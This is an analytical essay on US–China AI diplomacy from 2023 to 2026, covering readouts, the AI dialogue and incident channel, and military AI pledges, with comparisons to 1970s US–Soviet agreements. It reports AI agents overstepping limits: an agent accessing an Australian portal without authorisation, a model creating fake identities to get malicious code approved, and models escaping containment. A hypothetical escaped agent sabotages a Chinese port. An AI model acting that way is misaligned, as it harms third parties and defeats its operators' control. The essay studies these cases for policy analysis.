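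The INCSEA meetings continued after détente ended and after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* mentions one in Moscow in June 2016, and Mccurdy (2021), in *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*, reported another there in May 2021. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recalled that American and Russian delegations had toasted the fortieth anniversary with vodka. The mood had changed by the fiftieth, which came three months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

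Preventing collisions under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was much easier than agreeing on who may arm whom in Africa. Neither navy gained much from aiming its guns at the other, both could lose ships and men in an accident, and both had fairly direct control over their captains. The negotiators also left out some of the harder subjects. At American insistence, they wrote no rules for encounters between submarines, and they placed no limits on where the fleets could go. The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships sailing through waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea.

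The easier subject explains much of the decline in harassment, but probably not all of it. Fear of accidents and ordinary rules of seamanship both existed before 1972, yet the harassment continued until the two navies agreed on specific rules. Other changes may also have contributed to the decline. Winkler attributes many of the earlier incidents to the Soviet naval build-up and to American operations around Vietnam. The end of the Vietnam War should have reduced encounters, but the Soviet navy kept growing.

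The earlier calculation shows how clear rules can matter even when little is at stake. Suppose, again as an illustration, that harassing a ship is worth 2 and the penalty for being caught in a breach is 4. With a vague rule, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so the harassment continues. With a clear rule, it is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so even a modest penalty is enough to deter it. If the gain were 10, as in the first example, a penalty of 4 would not be enough even if detection were certain.

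Washington and Moscow could therefore have copied some features of the naval agreement in their wider rivalry, such as an annual meeting about suspected breaches and limits on crossing particular borders, but the stakes there would still have been higher. Specific rules would probably have restrained some conduct in Angola or the Horn of Africa that the Basic Principles did not, but probably no rule without a much larger penalty would have kept Soviet troops out of Afghanistan.

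## What have American and Chinese leaders jointly said about AI?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles, so officials in both countries could quote the same text. American and Chinese leaders do not appear to have signed anything on AI. After each meeting, each government publishes its own account, called a readout, of what the leaders discussed and agreed. If the two readouts contain nearly the same sentence, diplomats probably negotiated the wording in advance. If only one government reports a promise by the other, the other can deny having made it.

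### Biden and Xi, 2023–24

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. China's readout listed government talks on AI among several areas for dialogue but did not give the purpose of the AI talks. Press reports before the meeting had predicted a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, but neither government announced one.

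Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two governments again reported on them separately. The Americans said they had discussed each country's approach to AI safety and risk, and had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The US had said beforehand that those restrictions were not negotiable, so each delegation mainly wanted to discuss something the other did not. In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, China mentioned plans for a second round, but the two governments do not seem to have held one before Biden left office.

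Biden and Xi made a more precise statement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout was almost identical on this point. Both governments also reported that the leaders wanted military AI developed prudently and responsibly.

This was a new position for China. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. That September China declined to endorse a broader document on military AI at an international conference in Seoul. Two months later Xi accepted the narrower point about nuclear weapons.

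The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could use AI to detect a missile launch, judge whether the warning was genuine and recommend a response, and it would still comply as long as a person gave the order. Neither government had probably planned to let a machine give that order, so the promise probably required little change. Still, both published it, and a Chinese or American official who wanted to keep AI out of a launch decision could cite it. Biden left office two months later, and the two governments announced no procedure for implementing the statement.

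President Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They made no joint commitment on AI, though China's readout listed AI among promising areas for cooperation.

### "Strategic stability", May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to visit China since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, he and Xi agreed that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". This wording does not mention AI, but both governments have since presented their AI agreements as part of building this relationship, so a dispute about what the relationship requires could affect those agreements too.

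"Strategic stability" is an old term in nuclear arms control that usually means neither of two rivals has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, who studies China at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. She argues that they adopted the phrase for different purposes.

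In the American account, stability mostly meant making the rivalry manageable enough to do business. The White House emphasised aircraft orders, farm purchases, rare earths and understandings on Iran and North Korea. It described two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Liu thinks the word was revealing, because China can delay or quietly reduce its purchases, while a standing body gives the two governments a place to keep bargaining.

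China's account gave the phrase much more political content. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained that stability meant:

- keeping competition within "proper limits" and managing differences;
- respecting China's "core interests" and each country's path of development;
- basing the relationship on the three joint communiqués that the two countries had issued since 1972, which deal largely with Taiwan.

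Taiwan shows the difference most clearly. According to China's readout, Xi called it the most important issue in the relationship and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The White House did not mention Taiwan in its fact sheet. An American official could therefore sell weapons to Taiwan and see no connection with the May formula, while a Chinese official could regard the same sale as a breach of it. Liu says that Washington wants economic calm and Beijing wants political caution.

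Liu's article interprets public statements, and governments often write readouts with their own citizens in mind. But later statements support her view that Beijing attaches more meaning to the formula. In September the Chinese government published a version based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi returned to the new wording in November and said it gave the relationship new meaning. American officials were less attached to it. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads much of the negotiation with China, spoke of a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", omitting respect and fairness. If respect means respect for core interests, as Wang's explanation suggests, adding the word makes Taiwan more central to the formula.

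The resemblance to "peaceful coexistence" in 1972 is fairly strong, because in both cases Washington endorsed a general phrase that had a fuller meaning in the other government's doctrine. But Wang explained the Chinese meaning publicly and almost immediately, so American officials cannot claim that Beijing hid it.

Liu also noted that the Board of Trade was to deal with "non-sensitive goods", which suggested to her that it would not cover advanced chips, AI, military technology or export controls. AI therefore needed a separate arrangement, which the two governments announced four months later.

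### The New York talks

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider economic consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive.

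China's commerce ministry said that week that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, so this can only have been the first dialogue under Trump.

The public remarks that week were harder to reconcile. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic. He wrote that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He also wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later Xi, standing next to him, said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

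Roytburg points out that Xi's phrase closely echoed what several speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. She thinks it let Beijing appear more responsible than Washington, while Trump could claim that China shared his hands-off approach. Both leaders could then agree to talks, because talks did not oblige either to change his policy.

### The September texts side by side

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit came out late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese government published its own list of eight outcomes the next day, which Xinhua, the state news agency, carried as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The strategic stability formula is first on that list and AI is seventh.

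IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in full the three-sentence American passage on AI. The Chinese passage is almost a translation of it.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
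| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The match is close enough that officials almost certainly worked from one negotiated passage, so the September agreement on a dialogue and a channel is much firmer evidence of what both governments accepted than any remark at a press conference. But they promised only to exchange views about risks, not to reduce any particular risk, and to set up a channel at some unspecified time.

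The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. He signed an executive order replacing the older term on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its English text the day after supposedly agreeing to drop it. Xi may have accepted only that Americans would use their own word, or the White House may have overstated what he accepted.

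The difference matters little as long as American officials treat "SI" as a new name for all AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Someone who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel did not cover an accident with a more ordinary system, such as a drone that misidentified a target. The Chinese wording would cover the same accident if it counted as an "incident".

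The timing could have mattered too, since an exchange in October would have satisfied the White House's "by November" but not Beijing's "in November". An exchange in November would satisfy both. More seriously, neither government defined "exchange" or said who would attend, at what rank, or whether a conversation between the two presidents would count.

They also left "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's original proposal, which Roytburg described as a notification mechanism for AI incidents related to national security, was somewhat more specific on both points. The words "notification" and "national security" do not appear in the published passages. The channel lets a government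 send a warning, but neither text requires it to send one.

The governments might have used recent examples to define the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. In a British security test, an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Both cases involved American models, but neither seems to have affected China, and the September texts don't settle whether the United States would have to tell China about either.

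According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item does not mention AI, but the memorandum would presumably help after an accident with an automated weapon, because military officers would be the first to deal with it.

### How the two governments explained the dialogue

American officials immediately said the new dialogue would have limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China was more enthusiastic, at least in public, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway'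 for advancing AI*, 2026).

Outside observers were cautiously positive. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last longer. The AP report, which ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthrough and called China's one-page statement light on details.

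Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they could use the channel to alert each other to "serious incidents".

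This dialogue would be more useful than the one in the September texts. For example, if American and Chinese testers compared how they check a model for dangerous hacking ability, each country might learn something without revealing its models. But these were American expectations, which the Chinese government had not published as agreed terms. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

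The channel does not seem to have been ready by then. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing it.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, their third meeting of the year. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

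The most important claim about AI came from Bessent the next day, in an interview with the television channel CNBC. He counted an understanding on military AI among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
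- the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. The first applies to every military decision that involves AI, including which of several incoming drones a ship's defences should shoot down first. The second covers only major actions, so it would probably allow the ship's defences to select targets automatically. The third concerns the launch of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack in the morning and have machines carry it out for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima statement, because an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

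Bessent was speaking without a script, so it would be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty's. He presumably meant the narrower promise about major operations, since he returned to it. But without an agreed text, nobody can check which version Xi accepted. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

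### Did China confirm it?

China's readouts do not confirm Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view and does not mention military use.

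A longer Korean-language version, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자* (2026), also contains no military pledge. In it, Trump names "super intelligence", agriculture and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Xinhua uses "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks but "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's, which is further evidence that Beijing has not adopted the new name.

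Xinhua reports some joint decisions from the meeting, including an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship of strategic stability. The Chinese government therefore had an obvious place to mention an agreement on military AI, but did not mention one there.

There are at least two plausible explanations. Xi may have agreed with Trump in conversation while his officials preferred not to publish a limit on Chinese weapons. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent may have made it sound more specific. China's silence does not prove that Bessent invented the understanding, and Beijing does not seem to have denied it. But the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is better established, because both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more weapons, and for now the main evidence for it is the account of Bessent, who does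 not run the American armed forces.

A second claim about Shenzhen has even weaker support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase appears neither in Xinhua's two accounts nor in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview. Such an agreement would also have been a notable change for Trump, who had named the Justice Department as his guardrail only eight weeks earlier. BigGo's report that the two leaders discussed superintelligence with strong interest, without going into a specific definition, is easier to believe.

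### Chip restrictions in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they could not buy. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip available to China under licence.

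In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between their governments. When they met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

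The chip restrictions did not break any published promise on AI. The two governments had kept export controls out of the New York talks, and neither mentioned chips in its September passage on AI. Beijing could still complain that the restrictions were inconsistent with "fairness" or "respect" in the strategic stability formula, because both terms are vague. Loosening the controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, so he almost certainly did not welcome new ones just before he received Trump.

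Bessent saw no contradiction, saying that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two countries can compete over chips and still agree that people should authorise major attacks. But the two subjects are harder to separate in practice, because the same chips train the models that both armed forces may want to use.

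### The November exchange and the Miami summit

The AI dialogue probably did not hold a separate session in November, since neither government seems to have announced one. IANS had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably referred to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said on 10 November that this meeting would advance the dialogue. If IANS was right, the two governments kept their promise, since both readouts show that AI came up. But the Associated Press had understood the September statements to mean an AI-specific dialogue in November. The presidents met for an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran, so their meeting was a poor substitute for one between people who test AI models.

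Officials may have met without publicity, but the Chinese commerce ministry had announced the New York talks on AI within days. On 19 November, it also announced that the Board of Trade had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow soon. Anyone could therefore check that the trade arrangements from the same summits had led to a meeting, when it took place and what was planned next.

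Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort in Miami. Their agenda so far is mostly trade. They have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for Miami or a date for opening the incident channel. The action plan on strategic stability could include both, but Xinhua gave no deadline for it. The wider G20 is unlikely to add much on AI, because the United States has asked it not to try to govern the technology.

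## Would the US–China AI pledges hold in a crisis like October 1973?

In a hypothetical crisis, Chinese warships have surrounded Taiwan for what Beijing calls an exercise, and an American aircraft carrier is on its way. Meanwhile, an American AI company is testing how well its newest agent can find weaknesses in computer networks. The agent gets out of the test environment, reaches a container port in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, and shuts down the software that runs the cranes. The Chinese navy loads supplies at this port. Chinese specialists can see that the commands came from servers in the United States, but not whether anybody ordered them. The company's engineers don't notice for three hours, and nobody in the American government knows.

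The technical part is plausible. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed to recent cases in which companies' internal AI models had escaped containment and hacked third parties. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), reports that interference with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. A port is a less frightening target, so Beijing would probably have some hours to decide.

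### Does it count as an incident?

The 1973 consultation clause had a vague trigger, but the published texts on the AI incident channel state none. American officials have suggested two. In September they proposed a mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary of his speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Chinese government has not published a trigger.

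*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS, proposes a more careful definition: a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

Two events of 2026 show how much the choice matters. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government portal for medical statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. In the other event, Bessent said, the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

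| Possible test | Port case (hypothetical) | Australian service | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could affect national security | Yes | Perhaps Australia's, hardly China's | Perhaps, depending on the data |
| Serious, and involving the sender's own model | Yes, so Washington would send the alert | An American model, but probably not serious enough | A Chinese model, so Beijing would send the alert |
| Endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably | No | No |

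None of these tests clearly makes the Australian case reportable to China, which is defensible because China suffered no harm. But the imagined agent at the port fails in much the same way as the real one did, and Chinese officials who had heard about the real failure would find the one at the port easier to believe.

In the Kimi case, the American company that received the data was well placed to notice the leak, but by Bessent's description the alert would have to come from China, which might not know about it. It can also be hard to tell which country a model should be attributed to. Bessent noted that anyone in the world can import China's open models. The published texts do not settle whether Beijing should send the alert if a criminal group in a third country modifies one of those models and uses it against an American port.

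Karson and Koh would also exclude clearly adversarial incidents that officials have attributed to a state, which would help keep the channel from filling with accusations. In the port case, though, Chinese officials would use the channel because they did not know whether a state was responsible.

### Who must report it, how soon and to whom?

In October 1973, Sadat told the Soviet ambassador that war was imminent, and Brezhnev chose not to tell Nixon. In the port case, Washington has nothing to pass on until the company calls. No published term of the channel requires the company to call, and Bessent told Axios that even the American government's reviews of new models are voluntary.

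The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange arms control notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, explains that this model fits AI imperfectly because a government already has the facts about its own missiles, whereas private companies do the most advanced AI work. She adds that some of this year's hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them, in some cases months later.

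So a warning about the port has to pass from the engineers to their managers and lawyers, then to an American official, and finally to China. The announced channel covers only the last step, which is voluntary.

The only public guidance on timing is the word "promptly", which comes from the American side. The 1973 agreement used the word "immediately", which was hardly more precise, and American officials still took about six hours after ordering the nuclear alert to answer Brezhnev in writing. The existing telephone link between the US and Chinese defence ministries would be no quicker, because calls have to be arranged 48 hours in advance, according to Karson and Koh.

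Nobody has said publicly who will staff the new channel. In 1973 nearly everything went through Kissinger and Dobrynin, which was fast but left Moscow dependent on Kissinger's honesty. An American official with news of the port would instead have to choose among several offices. Bessent's Treasury Department led the talks, but AsiaOne notes that Washington divides AI among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, while China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department.

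The two countries' armed forces also have a crisis-communication working group, which met in Washington on 2–3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's summary, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but not AI.

The choice of people matters as much as the choice of office. At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. The mismatch would do more harm during a standoff than at a scheduled meeting, because an American engineer might be explaining server logs to a Chinese diplomat who could not judge whether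 they were genuine.

### What must the receiver do?

If the message reaches Beijing six hours after the cranes stopped, the published texts do not require Beijing to acknowledge it, share what its own specialists have found, or delay a response while the Americans investigate. The consultation clause in the 1973 agreement was also vague, but it obliged Washington and Moscow to make every effort to avert the risk of nuclear war.

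Chinese officials would also have good reason to doubt the message, because a government that had attacked the port on purpose would call it an accident too. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little a late message might achieve. Suppose the officials start out thinking accident and attack equally likely. They expect Washington to report an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and, as a cover story, in 60 per cent of attacks. Once the message arrives, the probability of an accident is

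0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6

which is only slightly higher than before. A warning that came before the cranes stopped would be far more convincing, since an attacker would rarely give one. If Washington managed such a warning in 30 per cent of accidents and gave one in only 2 per cent of attacks, the probability of an accident would be 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.01), or about 94 per cent.

Beijing would also draw conclusions from silence. On the first set of numbers, if no message comes, the probability of an accident falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. Without a channel, Chinese officials would not expect a message, so they could read less into its absence. A channel can therefore make an accident look more like an attack when American officials are silent only because the company has not told them. Karson and Koh accept that poor reporting within either country could cause misperception,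 but they would start work on the channel anyway, because AI risks are growing faster than reporting systems are likely to mature.

The calculation leaves out trust gained or lost earlier in the crisis. By the evening of 24 October 1973, Brezhnev had reason to doubt American assurances that Israel had stopped fighting, because Kissinger had been misleading Dobrynin for two weeks. If American officials had not been fully frank about the carrier's movements, they could not expect Beijing to believe them about the port.

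Xi might then write to Trump that, unless the attacks stop, China will have to consider steps of its own. When Brezhnev sent a similar letter, the Americans replied that such steps would violate Article II of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement. In the AI pledges, neither government makes a comparable promise not to retaliate, or threaten to retaliate, over an AI incident. An American reply would therefore have to rely on the UN Charter or on "strategic stability", which Beijing would be sure to interpret differently.

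### When is an action "major", and a human "involved"?

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has defined what counts as a major military operation or as human involvement.

The escaped agent does not breach this understanding, because it belongs to a company and no armed force launched it. If both countries then raised the readiness of their nuclear forces, as the United States did when it went to DEFCON 3, that would be dangerous but arguably not an "operation", because nobody would have attacked anything. A retaliatory Chinese cyberattack on an American port would be harder to classify, since it might cost hundreds of millions of dollars without killing anyone.

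Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposal AsiaOne describes, would judge cyberattacks by their target instead of their scale. She argues that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Officials would still argue about which infrastructure is strategic, but a port that supplies a navy would fairly clearly count.

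A deeper weakness is that the United States and the Soviet Union would have complied fully with the Shenzhen understanding had it existed in October 1973, because humans made all the most dangerous decisions. By one Soviet official's account, Brezhnev himself added the threat of unilateral steps. A group of American officials agreed on the alert after misreading a pause in the Soviet airlift.

But human judgement has sometimes prevented disaster. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov responded in September 1983 when his sensors reported five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. A machine following the doctrine of the day might have recommended a launch, although, according to the article,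 a very good one might have recommended restraint.

During the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers wanted conventional air strikes on the Soviet missiles. The same article concludes from this that a ban on machines starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear weapons. The Lima statement of 2024 does not cover such attacks.

Petrov also had few signals to interpret. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. An officer who approves forty machine recommendations in an hour is "involved" in each, but he is unlikely to catch the one that rests on a false reading. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control"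 because he fears that, without one, both could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

Neither government could check whether the other was keeping its pledge, either. Dobrynin learned of the American alert from the radio, and a ship's crew can photograph a gun pointed at them, but no satellite can show whether a Chinese commander weighed an AI recommendation or approved it without thinking. In the earlier calculation of when a pledge restrains a government, the probability that others will recognise a breach is therefore close to zero, and so is the expected penalty.

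Both governments may keep humans in charge regardless of the pledge, because no leader wants a machine to start a war without his approval. MacCarthy and Schonander argue similarly that neither country's decision in the Lima statement depended on the other accepting the same limit. This is a good reason to expect the restraint to survive a crisis, though it also suggests that the pledge may add little to it.

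### Would anyone answer the call?

The United States and China have been setting up crisis lines since 1998, when they agreed on a secure telephone link between their presidents. They added the defence link in 2008 and a line for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, find that Beijing has seldom used such lines when it mattered:

- After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
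- After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
- During House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither the American defence secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could reach his Chinese counterpart.
- In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on the link that Washington thought existed for such cases.

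The main success came in autumn 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that Trump would stage an attack before the election. General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his counterpart, reportedly saying, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Unofficial contacts had helped by passing Chinese fears on to the Pentagon.

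Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for Chinese silence. Officials below the top leadership cannot speak to a foreign government until their superiors decide on a response, which may take days. Many Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and they suspect that hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2020 call unless the leadership had already decided that it wanted to hear from Washington. This seems likely, since Beijing feared an attack and would have wanted reassurance.

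The Belgrade bombing is the closest precedent for the port case, because it was an American accident that harmed China, and Jiang still would not come to the telephone. If the roles were reversed and a Chinese company's agent cut off power to an American city, Washington would want an explanation at once, but Chinese officials might say nothing for days while their leaders decided what to admit. That case would be more dangerous because, as Al-Sayed points out, the 2022 American nuclear policy review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks of strategic consequence, which may include cyberattacks.

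A text hotline could help a little. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages, which gave officials time to read before they replied. Ruhl has suggested a text line on which a junior officer can confirm receipt without giving an answer, and Freeman and McFarland think this might suit the Chinese hierarchy. In the port case, the Americans would at least know that their explanation had arrived, though not whether anyone believed it.

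There is little evidence that hotlines prevent wars, since most of the messages are classified and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line. *Call me maybe*, a report for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, also finds that existing hotlines may fail under cyberattack or in a nuclear war. An AI agent that disabled a power network might also disable part of the hotline.

### What is different about AI

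Speed is probably the most serious difference from 1973. Officials in Washington had most of a night to answer Brezhnev's letter, and the Soviet leaders then had several hours to decide to ignore the alert. Jiang describes a case in which nobody would have that time. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes this for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. At the port, Chinese software might counterattack the American servers within seconds, and a hospital might be using them too.

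Attribution is also harder. In 1973 each superpower knew roughly whose aircraft and ships were moving but misjudged their purpose. At the port, Chinese officials would have to establish who built the agent and who was operating it before they could ask about its purpose.

The AI pledges have one advantage over the 1970s agreements, in that Washington and Beijing would have more reason to be honest about an escaped AI agent that nobody had sent. Neither would gain much from it, whereas in 1973 both superpowers hoped to gain something from the fighting, and Brezhnev could not have warned Nixon about the coming war without betraying a client's plans.

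There are some signs that Beijing sees the risk similarly. Karson and Koh note that Xi has warned of "technological loss of control" and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Bessent said in the interview Brown reported that the Kimi leak had helped the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was, but as the sponsor of the channel he had an interest in saying so.

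This common interest would be weaker during a standoff over Taiwan. An American admission about the port would reveal what the agent could do, and Beijing could use it to demand that the carrier turn back. American officials might wait until they were certain of the facts, and by then Beijing would be less likely to believe a warning. But Beijing took Milley's call in 2020, when it feared an attack and wanted assurance that none was coming. The stopped cranes would give it a similar reason to answer, though the American caller could explain them only if the company had disclosed what its agent had done.

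## Should leaders issue such statements on AI, and how should they be worded?

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023) urged Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each president would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would help prepare the next round of talks.

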